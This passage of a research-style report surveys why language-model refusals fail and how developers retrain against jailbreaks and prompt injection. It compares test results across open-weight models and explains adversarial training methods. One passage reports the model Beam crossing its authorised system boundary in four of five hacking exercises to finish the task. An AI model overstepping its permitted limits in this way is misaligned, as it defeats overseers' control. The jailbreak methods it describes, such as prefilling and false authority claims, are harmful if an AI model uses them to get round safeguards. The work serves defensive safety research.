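If refusal has a weight of two-thirds, for example, one extra point of refusal offsets two points of lost compliance. A model that refused everything would score 67%, higher than a model that got 60% on both measures. A weighted harmonic mean would prevent this, since it falls to zero when either rate does. Whatever the formula, a buyer who runs a medical helpline should look at $C$ separately, because the weighting reflects how severe the harms are, not how often honest users will ask about them.

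The index tests closed models through their developers' own interfaces, and open-weight models on local machines without safety classifiers. This fairly represents what a motivated attacker would face, but it is an unfair comparison of refusal training, because a closed model gets credit when its provider's filter blocks a request the model would have answered. The launch article therefore also separates refusals by the model from refusals by the provider's interface. A company that plans to host a model itself needs the model's own refusal rate, while a customer of the provider benefits from both the model's refusals and the interface's.

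Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* that developers should measure a model's dangerous capabilities before adding safety measures, and then test whether those measures work. Having both results makes a refusal rate easier to interpret, because a jailbreak matters less if the model lacks dangerous capabilities.

### What can distort the score

Iris marks even safe partial answers to harmful requests as failures, so a model trained to give them, like GPT-5, would score worse than one that simply refuses. Detailed rubrics avoid this problem. *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) has a separate rubric of four to seven yes-or-no questions for each of its 500 adversarial prompts. But if a judge using a rubric scores each response alone, two responses that each contain half of the necessary details can both pass as safe.

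Knight and colleagues also wrote a harmless counterpart for every adversarial prompt to avoid rewarding models that refuse everything. In agent tests, a model can also look safe because it is incompetent. Nemotron 3 Ultra carried out only 4.6% of the injected goals in one of Reflection's prompt injection tests, but it completed only 21.7% of its users' tasks even when there was no attack. Reflection notes that the model's low attack success rate is partly due to it not acting at all.

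The judge in Beam's safety training is set up much like the one in Iris. If the training judge often accepts responses that open with a refusal but then give the information anyway, training will make such responses more common, and a similar judge in the test will accept them too. The human check on 600 responses would catch this only if the sample included enough responses from models that had already been trained against the judge. A stronger check would be to use a different judge, or to have people read a sample of the finished model's responses that passed.

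Finally, the developer may already have seen the attacks. Reflection ran Iris throughout safety training to find regressions, and Gray Swan's tests also took place during development. Even if no test prompt enters the training data, choosing between versions of a model by their test scores gradually fits the model to the test. Reflection plans to release Iris publicly, which will help other researchers but also let any developer train on it.

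Scale AI keeps some FORTRESS prompts private to prevent this kind of contamination, and Gray Swan also keeps its benchmark items private. This keeps the exact prompts out of training data, but not the attack methods behind them. Beam's training included synthetic jailbreaks from Gray Swan, so a private Gray Swan test may still use kinds of attack that Beam was trained on. A buyer who wants to know how Beam handles unfamiliar attacks would do better to hire a team that had no part in its training, and to let the team keep trying after the first refusal.

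## Why strong programming models can refuse unreliably

In tests from 2025 and 2026, some strong programming models refused well, others refused badly, and several did well on some tests and badly on others. These results don't fit the idea that training on code weakens refusals, which would make the best programming models the easiest to misuse.

### Government tests of Chinese models

GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when the Chinese company Z.ai released it in June 2026. CAISI rated it about as capable as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, compared with 81.0% for GPT-5.5. The gap was much wider on a private CAISI test of rewriting programs in another language, where GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 78.0%.

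Each of CAISI's 30 hacking requests stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose. CAISI sent the requests both as written and with a jailbreak, using whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on each model. GLM-5.2 still refused most of the requests, and the jailbreak tended to make its responses less detailed.

The ten tasks on which GLM-5.2 never refused came from ExploitBench. In this test, an agent gets a vulnerable version of the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, along with the patch for the flaw, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. GLM-5.2 had resisted public jailbreaks, but it gave practical help with hacking without one when the request looked like a technical job.

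Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026, behaved similarly. In joint tests, the UK's AI Security Institute and CAISI found that its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploit development or an attack on a simulated company network (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). It scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, and completed the 32-step network attack in one of ten attempts. For now, Kimi K3's limited skill does more than its refusals to contain this kind of harm, since it never achieved the most serious kind of exploit on any of the 41 tasks, while the strongest models did so on about 20.

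DeepSeek's models have been much easier to jailbreak. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (September 2025) reports results for three of them. The most secure, R1-0528, answered 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. As an agent, it was also 12 times as likely as the American models to follow an attacker's planted instructions.

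CAISI (2026) later placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the best American models in capability, with 74% on SWE-Bench Verified, but didn't evaluate refusals. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) did. V4 Pro blocked every harmful request made plainly, but under three kinds of attack it gave harmful help 98% to 100% of the time in every domain. One attack, a publicly shared jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model, worked every time without changes, and the jailbroken model kept nearly all of its skill in biology, chemistry and coding.

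### Thirteen open-weight models on the same tests

The *Beam Model Technical Report* allows a broader comparison because Reflection ran its safety tests on Beam and 12 other open-weight models. The table combines those results with scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1, the command-line test. "Declined" is the average refusal or pivot rate over the harm categories in the Iris conversations. "Helped malicious user" comes from the adaptive agent test. The last column shows how often planted instructions succeeded in Reflection's two simulated environments without the protective policy. A dash means Reflection gives no figure.

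| Model | Terminal-Bench | Declined | Helped malicious user | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 90.6% | 70.0% | 4.4% | 0.0% / 0.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 88.3% | 74.7% | 7.0% | 0.0% / 0.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 88.2% | 72.8% | 9.8% | 0.1% / 0.0% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 86.6% | 76.2% | 12.8% | 0.6% / 0.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 81.0% | 65.3% | 21.0% | – |
| Beam | 80.1% | 88.9% | 14.5% | 3.1% / 3.6% |
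| Inkling 1T | 63.8% | 79.1% | 37.0% | 43.4% / 45.4% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 56.4% | 80.6% | 44.1% | 1.2% / 4.6% |
| Muse Glimmer | – | 85.7% | 18.6% | 3.0% / 17.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | – | 84.1% | 47.0% | 32.5% / 38.6% |
| Kimi K2.6 | – | 72.4% | 23.3% | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | – | 55.8% | 13.7% | 0.9% / 2.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | – | 46.5% | 52.7% | 17.9% / 10.0% |

Beam declined the most harmful requests in conversation. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash declined far fewer, but they helped the malicious user less than half as often as Beam did and almost never followed planted instructions. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B ranked third in conversation but second to last with the malicious user. DeepSeek V4 Pro ranked second to last in conversation but did slightly better than Beam with the malicious user.

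Across all 13 models, the rank correlation between the two tests is −0.09, so a model's rank on one test doesn't predict its rank on the other. Using only the harm categories that both tests cover gives a similar correlation of −0.15. Adversarial robustness is therefore several properties, and a developer can achieve one without the others. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) accordingly reports separate evaluations for fixed jailbreaks, multi-turn jailbreaks, prompt injection and agent tasks.

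The better programming models were harder to misuse as agents. The eight models with Terminal-Bench scores rank in the same order by skill as by resistance to the malicious user, except that Beam and GLM-5.2 swap places. Weaker models didn't score well on resistance here by failing at the harmful task, though Nemotron 3 Ultra partly did on prompt injection.

In conversation, by contrast, the stronger programming models tended to decline less often. The five best at programming all come from Chinese companies, though, so their developers' policies could explain this as easily as their training on code. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 give a cleaner comparison because they have the same developer and the same size. GLM-5.3 was better at programming, declined more harmful requests and helped the malicious user about half as often.

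Prompt injection also seems easier to fix than the other weaknesses, at least when the attack doesn't change. When Reflection added its short written policy, Inkling 1T's failure rate in the first environment fell from 43.4% to 1.1%, and GPT-OSS-120B's fell from 32.5% to 5.2%. Inkling evidently could ignore planted instructions but didn't by default.

### Filters, rivals and home-made tests

CAISI's comparisons can't show whose refusal training works better, because the American closed models kept their providers' filters and the Chinese open-weight models ran without any. The Safety Index has the same weakness. The 2025 gap between 94% and 8% has a similar problem, since three of the four American models in that evaluation were closed.

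A filter can hide an almost complete failure of refusal training. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026) describes a test in which an agent is asked to get around the safety screening that DNA manufacturers use. With OpenAI's biological filters off, an early variant of the model refused only 2.1% of the requests, although earlier pre-release models had refused all of them. With the production filters on, every variant refused every request, so someone testing the public service would not have seen the failure.

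Struppek and his colleagues may instead have overestimated how often DeepSeek V4 Pro itself refuses plain requests, because they used DeepSeek's own interface, where a filter may have blocked some of them. V4 Pro declined only 55.8% of harmful requests in Reflection's tests, but those tests also included disguised requests and milder harms, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

CAISI also has a political role. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models, and NIST published the 2025 results with a statement from the Commerce Secretary that "American AI dominates". This is a good reason to be wary of what the agency chooses to measure and emphasise, but a weaker reason to doubt its measurements. CAISI also reported that public hijacking attacks never succeeded against GLM-5.2, which a purely hostile assessor would probably have played down. FAR.AI, which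 is not a government body, found DeepSeek V4 Pro as easy to jailbreak as CAISI had found the model's predecessor.

Reflection's conversation test favours Beam, because Reflection trained Beam on the same policy and with a similar judge. This probably explains some of Beam's lead in conversation. Beam's results against the malicious user and prompt injection are more trustworthy, because Reflection had no reason to design tests that its competitors would win.

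### Closed models that do well at both

GPT-6 Astra is the clearest evidence that a strong programming model can also refuse well. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it scored 100% on ExploitBench when OpenAI tested it with the special access reserved for defensive work. On OpenAI's own hacking jailbreaks, it refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI credits new training techniques for the improvement but doesn't describe them. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra handled unsafe requests better while refusing fewer harmless ones, so the gain didn't come from refusing everything that mentioned hacking.

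The developer ran these tests on its own model, and about one jailbreak request in 12 still got through. But the improvement from 59% to 91.5% came as Astra's hacking ability also rose sharply, which suggests that programming skill doesn't inevitably weaken refusals.

Anthropic's results are more mixed, and show that even among the best models, progress in one kind of refusal doesn't guarantee progress in another. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a prompt injection benchmark from Gray Swan. Mythos 5.1 refused malicious programming requests about as often as other recent Claude models, but gave poor responses to single harmful messages somewhat more often. Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 did, but it also refused legitimate hacking-related requests more often.

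The GPT-6.2 episode shows that refusals in one domain can disappear between two strong models and return without a new generation of model. After SecureBio reported the 2.1% refusal rate, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused every request in the test with the same filters off, and SecureBio finished its assessment within two weeks of that first report. In some cases, the early variant had responded to the danger by swapping the dangerous DNA sequence for a harmless one, but it still helped with the evasion, and the same method could work on a dangerous sequence.

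### What training on code leaves out

Test suites for most programming tasks don't reward refusing, which explains why practice on code doesn't improve refusals. It doesn't explain why refusals fail, though it is often given as the reason. Under the safety-drift formula from Cho and colleagues, a reward unrelated to safety need not damage it, and the stronger programming models in Reflection's agent test were safer. Training on code could still have weakened refusals that safety training later restored, but we can't tell from the finished models.

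The missing reward for refusal fits the ExploitBench results better, because an exploit task resembles the technical tasks that earn reward in training. Unless training also rewards the model for declining dangerous technical tasks, it gives the model no incentive to treat them differently from the rest.

Training on code has had no consistent effect on how models answer hacking questions in conversation. If this tendency extended to those questions, hacking should be a weak category, but none of the 13 models had its lowest refusal rate there. Six refused hacking requests more often than their own average, six refused them less often, and Beam refused them at its average rate. Biological weapons was the weakest category for nine of the 13, including Beam.

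A small share of safety data is enough for good results on requests like those in the training data, although the small amount is also a popular explanation for unreliable refusal. Safety data formed only a small part of the training for Beam's alignment teacher, and Beam still declined more harmful requests in conversation than any other open-weight model in the comparison.

The range of situations in the training data seems to matter more. Most of Beam's safety tasks in reinforcement learning were single messages, and Beam did best in conversation and less well as an agent with a persistent user. This fits the idea that a model refuses best in the kinds of situations it was trained on. The evidence is only suggestive, because the developers of Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash haven't published comparable breakdowns. Those models may have had more agent safety training, or they may have been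 better at recognising where a conversation was heading.

### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), the best-known account of why jailbreaks work, describes two failures of safety training. In **competing objectives**, a prompt makes refusing conflict with the model's training to be helpful, follow instructions and continue text naturally. In **mismatched generalisation**, a harmful request takes a form, such as an unusual encoding, that the model can understand from pretraining but that its safety training never covered.

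The ideal outcome of RLHF, given earlier, shows how both failures work. Suppose the model can only refuse or comply. Let $s$ be the score a refusal gains for safety, and $h$ the score that complying gains for helpfulness. Then

$$\log\frac{P(\text{refuse})}{P(\text{comply})} = \log\frac{P_{\text{ref}}(\text{refuse})}{P_{\text{ref}}(\text{comply})} + \frac{s-h}{\beta},$$

where $P_{\text{ref}}$ gives the probabilities before RLHF and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from them. An attacker can reduce the learned gap $s-h$, or write a prompt that makes complying the more natural continuation in the first place. The table uses invented numbers with $\beta = 0.5$.

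| Prompt | Odds of refusing before RLHF | Gap $s-h$ | Chance of a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 9 to 1 | 2 | 0.2% |
| Refusing seems unhelpful | 9 to 1 | 0.5 | 3.9% |
| Refusing seems unhelpful, and complying seems natural | 1 to 9 | 0.5 | 77% |
| Unfamiliar form | 9 to 1 | 0 | 10% |
| Unfamiliar form, and complying seems natural | 1 to 9 | 0 | 90% |

The second and third rows show competing objectives, where safety training still has an effect but other pressures offset it. In the last two rows, safety training has no effect, so the model behaves as it did before RLHF. Combining two moderate changes is far more damaging than making either alone, which helps explain why attackers often combine techniques.

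DeepSeek V4 Pro fits this account well. It refused every plain harmful request, so it had learned that such requests call for refusal, but false claims of authority and prefilled answers still got it to comply. The prefilling result also fits the evidence that refusals can depend on only the first few tokens of a response. GLM-5.2's resistance to public jailbreaks shows that an open-weight model can be good at programming without having these failures.

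Competing objectives can also lead a model to break a rule without an attacker. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes hacking exercises in which Gray Swan told Beam which systems it could touch. Beam stayed within that limit in all five runs where it could solve the exercise by doing so, but crossed it in four of five where the only solution lay outside. The sample is tiny, but the difference is what one would expect if the objective of finishing the task competes with the rule.

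Wei and his colleagues argued that making models larger wouldn't solve either problem alone. A larger model still has competing objectives, and it understands more forms of request that safety training may have missed. They recommended making safety training as sophisticated as the model's other abilities. Results since then partly support them. Reflection's larger alignment teacher distinguished harmless requests from harmful ones better with the same data, so size helps with some errors. But GPT-6 Astra's large gain in jailbreak resistance came with new robustness training, and OpenAI doesn't attribute the gain to greater capability.

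A related explanation is that refusals depend more on wording than on intent. The evidence for this is that Beam refuses harmful requests less often when they are framed innocently, and that disguising a request was enough to get an answer in the earlier experiments. GLM-5.2's ExploitBench results are weaker evidence because the 30 hacking requests stated a malicious purpose while the exploit tasks were technical exercises, so both the wording and the apparent intent changed. A better test would keep the task the same and change only its stated purpose, then only its vocabulary.

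The gap between average and worst-case behavior explains Beam's results against Gray Swan's automated attacker well, but it explains DeepSeek V4 Pro's failure less well. The jailbreak works on V4 Pro every time, so it isn't a rare failure hidden in an average, and DeepSeek could have found it by trying a public jailbreak for its earlier model on V4 Pro.

### Work that may not call for a refusal

Security engineers write exploits to prove that a flaw is serious, to test a fix or to persuade a company to act. An attacker may ask for the same code. A model that helps with ExploitBench could therefore be correctly following a permissive policy. In the test where a malicious user's harmful goal became clear, Kimi K3 helped in only 7.0% of runs, but its safeguards didn't prevent exploit development or the simulated network attack. These results are consistent if Kimi K3 refuses when someone shows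 a harmful purpose and otherwise treats hacking as ordinary engineering.

This is the most convincing explanation for the ExploitBench results, and better refusal training would solve only part of the problem. The text of a request often can't show whether the sender is a defender. OpenAI partly addresses this by limiting Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to approved users and having the model refuse more hacking requests from accounts OpenAI considers risky. Z.ai and Moonshot can do something similar on their own services, but not for people who download the weights. They have to choose a single policy for all of those users, and a policy strict enough to stop attackers would also turn away many defenders.

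Developers also disagree about what a model should refuse. Meta's Muse Glimmer declined 91.5% of harmful requests about radiological and nuclear weapons but only 71.4% of those for sexual content. Beam declined 96.0% of the sexual content requests. GPT-OSS-120B declined 95.0% of hate speech requests and 72.3% of those about self-harm. Some of these differences probably reflect developers' choices, because Reflection scores every model by Reflection's policy. A model whose developer allows more adult fiction would get a lower score even if it behaved exactly as intended.

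When a model refuses a plain request but answers the same request under a jailbreak, policy can't explain the failure, because the refusal shows what the developer intended. DeepSeek V4 Pro fits this pattern, so the best explanation is weak training against known attacks. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 helped with exploit development without a jailbreak, so their developers more likely either allowed the work or never trained the models to recognise when it was dangerous. More jailbreak examples in training could help V4 Pro but would do little for the other two.

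## Finding failures and retraining on them

A developer who knows why a refusal failed can write training data aimed at that cause. This usually becomes a loop in which the developer attacks the current model, sorts the failures, adds examples, retrains, and attacks again with methods left out of the training.

### One round of repair

Both people and programs attacked Beam. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection hired two companies for red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), Handshake for 1,000 hours and Mercor for 500. Their testers covered 13 kinds of harm and attacked versions of the alignment teacher as well as the finished model. Reflection trained on the failures from earlier rounds. Its own staff made more than 2,000 further attempts over 96 hours, guided by a list of 19 families of attack. Automated attackers added variety in some categories,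 and the safety team read the violations they found. Without that check, harmless answers mislabeled as violations could enter the training data and teach the model to over-refuse.

The next step is to find the cause of each failure. A simple first test is to resend the request without the disguise. If the model refuses the plain version, the disguise caused the failure, and training on more disguised examples may help. If the model answers it, either the training data missed that kind of harm or the policy allows the request. A model that refuses a new request but continues a harmful answer already under way needs training examples that stop partway through such an answer.

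The developer then adds harmful examples of the same kind, along with harmless ones that share their wording or disguise. In each SFT round, Reflection searched for both successful attacks and harmless prompts that its model wrongly refused, to use as training data.

After retraining, the old attacks should fail because the model was trained on them, so a useful retest needs kinds of attack that the developer kept out of training altogether. Reflection reports the hours of testing but not the number of failures found in each round, so outsiders can't tell whether that number fell. After the last round, Gray Swan's automated attacker still had a high break rate in most domains.

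### Training against the worst prompt

Adversarial training builds the attack into the training objective. Let $x$ be a harmful request, $h$ a harmful answer and $r$ a refusal. The developer solves

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,h)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \Delta}\; \log \pi_\theta(h \mid x+\delta) - \log \pi_\theta(r \mid x+\delta)\Big],$$

where $\delta$ is a change to the request and $\Delta$ is the set of changes the attacker may make. The inner maximum is the attacker's search for the change that most favours the harmful answer over the refusal. The outer minimum is the developer's adjustment of the weights in response.

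No search can cover every possible change. Beam's vocabulary has about 152,000 tokens, so a string of just 20 tokens can take more than $10^{103}$ forms. If the search tries only a subset $S$ of the allowed changes, then, writing $\mathcal{L}$ for the expression inside the brackets,

$$\max_{\delta \in S} \mathcal{L} \;\le\; \max_{\delta \in \Delta} \mathcal{L}.$$

Training lowers the left side, but an attacker needs only one bad prompt that counts towards the right side. Each weight update can also change which prompt is worst, so the search has to start again.

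Many methods make attacks easier to find by altering the numbers that represent each token rather than the tokens. This finds strong attacks close to each training prompt, but an ordinary rewording may be far from all of these attacks. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, note that models can resist optimised strings and still fail when someone translates the request. They attribute this to training that poorly covers the prompts people naturally write, which a better search around the same training prompts wouldn't fix.

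Their remedy starts from harmful answers and uses a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage, to write prompts that might have led to them. For each of 100 harmful behaviours, the model writes 1,000 prompts. The researchers keep the 16 that work best and run adversarial training around those. They also prove that the worst-case loss on generated prompts, averaged over prompts, differs from the loss on real ones by at most $2M\varepsilon$, where $M$ is the largest possible loss and $\varepsilon$ is the distance between the generator's distribution of prompts and the real one. The bound shows how closely generated prompts must match real ones, but nobody can measure $\varepsilon$ for attacks that people have yet to invent.

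### Robust because it refuses everything

R2D2, a form of adversarial training released with HarmBench in 2024, keeps a pool of attack prompts and repeatedly updates some of them against the current model. In *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry*, Lan, Li and colleagues (2026) followed a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model through 500 training steps. They tested it with a fixed set of attacks and with new attacks built for each version of the model. They built the new attacks with GCG, which searches for adversarial suffixes, and AutoDAN, which searches for readable jailbreak prompts. The last column gives the share of 60 ordinary prompts that got a clearly helpful answer.

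| Step | Fixed attacks | New GCG attacks | New AutoDAN attacks | XSTest refused | Clearly helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| 250 | 3.5% | 41.5% | 15.8% | 66.4% | 15.0% |
| 500 | 25.0% | 61.3% | 27.0% | 22.8% | 25.0% |

At step 50, the model resisted every attack but was useless. As it became more helpful, the attacks began to work again. A developer who tested the step-250 model only with the fixed attacks would have reported a 3.5% success rate, although new GCG attacks succeeded 41.5% of the time. R2D2 did improve robustness, since the same model after 500 steps of ordinary SFT failed on 57.8% of the fixed attacks. But the SFT model is a weak baseline for safety, because it was trained on general conversation and refused only 7.6% of XSTest's harmless prompts.

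Lan and colleagues also looked for the direction in the model's activations that best controlled refusal with little effect on the model's predictions on safe prompts. Up to step 100, the best direction was in layer 23 or 24. By step 250, it was in the first layer and scored much lower on controlling refusal. The candidate directions remained nearly parallel throughout, so there was no sign that training had produced independent backup directions for refusal.

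When the researchers removed the three main directions in that layer from the step-500 model, every fixed attack failed, but XSTest refusals rose from 22.8% to 96.8% and clearly helpful answers fell from 25.0% to 3.3%. The same small part of the activations evidently affected both resistance to attack and over-refusal, which would explain why R2D2 had trouble improving one without worsening the other. This result comes from one run on one small model, and the layers involved may well differ elsewhere.

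### Grouping the wordings of one request

Wu and colleagues, whose training data repeats each request in seven disguises, try to make the disguise irrelevant rather than search for a worst case during training. The model first learns to restate the plain request and then to respond as it would have without the disguise. The table shows what each component contributed on Qwen2.5-7B. The middle column is the average refusal rate on five altered versions of a set of harmful requests.

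| Training | Altered harmful requests refused | Difficult harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.1% | 25.7% |
| Harmful examples only | 38.7% | 65.6% |
| Plain harmless examples added | 40.8% | 72.7% |
| Disguised harmless examples added | 43.6% | 76.0% |
| Plain harmless examples, with restating | 47.5% | 52.9% |
| Disguised harmless examples, with restating | 63.6% | 69.7% |
| Two-stage version | 63.7% | 56.0% |
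| Version with consistency penalty | 46.7% | 17.4% |

Adding harmless examples in the same disguises didn't reduce over-refusal in Wu and colleagues' experiment, although it greatly reduced it in the WildJailbreak experiment. WildJailbreak had far more examples, and its harmless requests were about similar subjects to the harmful ones, whereas Wu and colleagues used general instructions. Matching the disguise alone is probably not enough to reduce over-refusal.

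The order of training also mattered. The two-stage version trains first on disguised requests, both harmful and harmless, and then on the harmful ones again along with plain harmless requests. When the stages were reversed, the model refused 22.2% of the altered harmful requests, the same as before any training. A developer who adds new data in successive rounds could similarly undo an earlier fix.

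### Practising recovery from the model's own mistakes

Reasoning models can reason their way into answering harmful requests, and training examples they did not write may not resemble the reasoning that leads them to do so. *Self-ReSET* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore collects the model's own failures during reinforcement learning. A guard model checks the reasoning as the model writes it and flags the point where it becomes unsafe. The training program saves the reasoning up to that point. Later rollouts start from these saved openings, and the model earns a reward if it still reaches a safe answer. The program discards the oldest openings as new ones arrive, so the model trains on its recent mistakes.

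Starting rollouts from the saved openings of failures helps with rare failures, which seldom appear in a group of eight ordinary rollouts. If the model recovers from a saved opening half the time, 99.2% of groups will contain both successes and failures, so the model can learn from nearly every group.

The researchers trained on 1,500 harmful and 1,500 harmless requests, none of them disguised. Each cell gives the share of safe answers on FORTRESS's adversarial prompts, then the share of XSTest's harmless prompts that the model answered.

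| Model | Before | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Fixed unsafe openings | Self-ReSET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49.6% / 91.2% | 66.4% / 95.2% | 69.5% / 94.0% | 82.4% / 96.4% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 48.0% / 96.4% | 74.2% / 91.2% | 81.5% / 94.4% | 87.7% / 98.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.9% / 98.8% | 62.7% / 98.5% | 62.5% / 96.2% | 77.2% / 96.4% |

Self-ReSET had the best safety score on every model, and over-refusal rose only on Qwen3-8B, by 2.4 points. Scores on competition mathematics rose slightly. This is the best trade-off among the four methods in this section that train on attacks or failures, though each study used different models and tests. The method was much weaker against reasoning that slides gradually towards compliance. On a set of such cases, the two R1 models gave safe answers only 23.5% and 37% of the time, up from zero. The guard model may also miss these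 gradual changes, which would keep them out of the training data.

In *Reasoned Safety Alignment*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) have a model draft a short summary of its intended answer and check it against a safety policy before replying, because harm that is disguised in a request is usually obvious in the answer. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 80,000 examples and tested it with TAP, an automated attacker that adapts to the model's replies and was not used to generate the training data. A classifier that was not used in training judged 49.5% of the model's answers safe before this training, 89.1% after SFT and 99.7% after reinforcement learning. The share of XSTest's harmless prompts that the model answered also rose from 93.6% to 99.2%, but its score on a programming test fell from 65.9% to 60.4%.

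After SFT alone, the drafts can contain the harmful information. A company hosting the model can hide the drafts, but anyone running the weights can read them. Cao and colleagues therefore also reward safe drafts during reinforcement learning, and report that this largely removes the problem.

### Trick questions

In *Beyond Routine Compliance*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on questions mostly unrelated to safety. They built 72,000 examples from a Chinese forum known for absurd questions, such as "My wallet became lighter after shopping. Does that mean I am healthier?" They gave a copy of the model an explanation of each trick, and used on-policy distillation to train the model to match that copy without seeing the explanation. They hoped that a model used to questioning misleading premises would also recognize disguised harmful requests.

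They then gave each model the same safety SFT on 5,000 examples without jailbreaks, either directly or after the trick questions. The table shows the share of WildJailbreak's disguised requests that got an unsafe or borderline answer.

| Model | Before | Trick questions | Safety SFT | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 83% | 72% | 83% | 73% |
| Qwen3-4B | 82% | 64% | 74% | 53% |
| Qwen3-8B | 77% | 47% | 65% | 41% |

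Adding trick questions before safety SFT lowered the failure rate by an average of 12.0 points across three tests and three models. It also raised refusals of harmless XSTest prompts by 0.8 to 2.0 points. When a much stronger safety method replaced SFT, adding the questions lowered the failure rate by an average of only 2.4 points, and two of the nine results got worse.

The reason for the gain is less certain than the gain itself. Judging by their written reasoning, models trained with and without the trick questions worked out the real request about equally often after safety SFT, which doesn't fit the idea that the trick questions taught models to recognize disguised requests. But the models trained with them applied a safety rule before planning a harmful answer about 15 percentage points more often.

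Safety examples may also have contributed to the result, because 681 of the 72,000 questions were related to safety and the researchers didn't test the effect of removing them. That is under 1%, but Yong and Bach restored refusals with as few as 50 examples. The researchers also didn't run the same distillation on ordinary questions, which would show whether the tricks mattered at all. Each result comes from a single training run.

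### Telling a real gain from a false one

Keeping whole classes of attack out of training is a good way to test whether a model has learned more than its training examples. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) applies this test to a defence that adjusts selected attention heads. The researchers trained one copy of the defence only on plain harmful requests and another on plain requests, human-written jailbreaks and GCG attacks. The first rejected 96.4% of attacks on average and the second 96.6%, so the defence evidently didn't depend on having seen each kind of attack. Both refused about 10% of the harmless prompts in an over-refusal test.

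Testing a model on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones shows whether it gained robustness by refusing more, but one set of these prompts may not be enough. After Cao and colleagues' reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B answered 99.6% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, up from 94.4%. But it answered only 88.8% of harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, down from 99.2%, a rise in over-refusal that testing on XSTest alone would not have shown.

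An attacker who adapts to the repaired model is the hardest test, and it can change which defence looks best. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) compares two ways of teaching a model to ignore prompt injection. Output matching trains the model to write the same output with and without the injected text, while activation matching trains its internal activations to match just before it starts to respond. On GPT-OSS-20B, fixed injections from one benchmark succeeded 4.4% of the time against output matching and 29.6% against activation matching. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker against each repaired model, on tasks from another benchmark. The order reversed, and attacks succeeded 57.4% of the time against output matching and 37.0% against activation matching.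 On a small Gemma model, both defences stopped nearly all the fixed injections, but neither held up against the trained attacker.

Fixed attacks also understate the difference between Wu and colleagues' two versions. On unfamiliar kinds of attack, their average failure rates were less than three points apart. When GCG optimised its attacks against each model, it succeeded 8.9% of the time against the two-stage version and 21.8% against the one with the consistency penalty. The penalty lowered over-refusal, but it reduced robustness more than the results on fixed attacks indicated.

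*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that many published defences fail once attackers adapt to them. Even when a defence holds up against an adaptive attacker, the result applies only to attackers of about the same skill and persistence.

### What training cannot supply

A company that hosts a model can make repeated attempts less likely to succeed. If a model complies with 1% of independent attempts, an attacker who makes 200 has an 87% chance of at least one success. Closing the account after ten attempts cuts that chance to 9.6%. Allowing all 200 attempts but adding a filter that independently catches 90% of the harmful answers would cut it to 18%. Real attackers can open new accounts, and filters tend to miss some of the same disguises as the model, so the benefit would be smaller in practice.

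Monitoring can also catch harm that refusing individual requests can't prevent, such as a harmful project split into innocent-looking requests over several days. Account controls, like those OpenAI uses for Astra, let a provider give verified security researchers help that it denies to other users. Providers can also add failures found in real use to the next round of training.

Once the weights are public, the developer can't impose any of this on someone running a private copy. An attacker can also run GCG, which requires access to the model's internal calculations, directly on the copy and make as many attempts as the hardware allows. Reflection provides an email address for reporting misuse and vulnerabilities, but attackers working on private copies are unlikely to write to it, so the failures they find will probably be missing from Reflection's next round of repairs.
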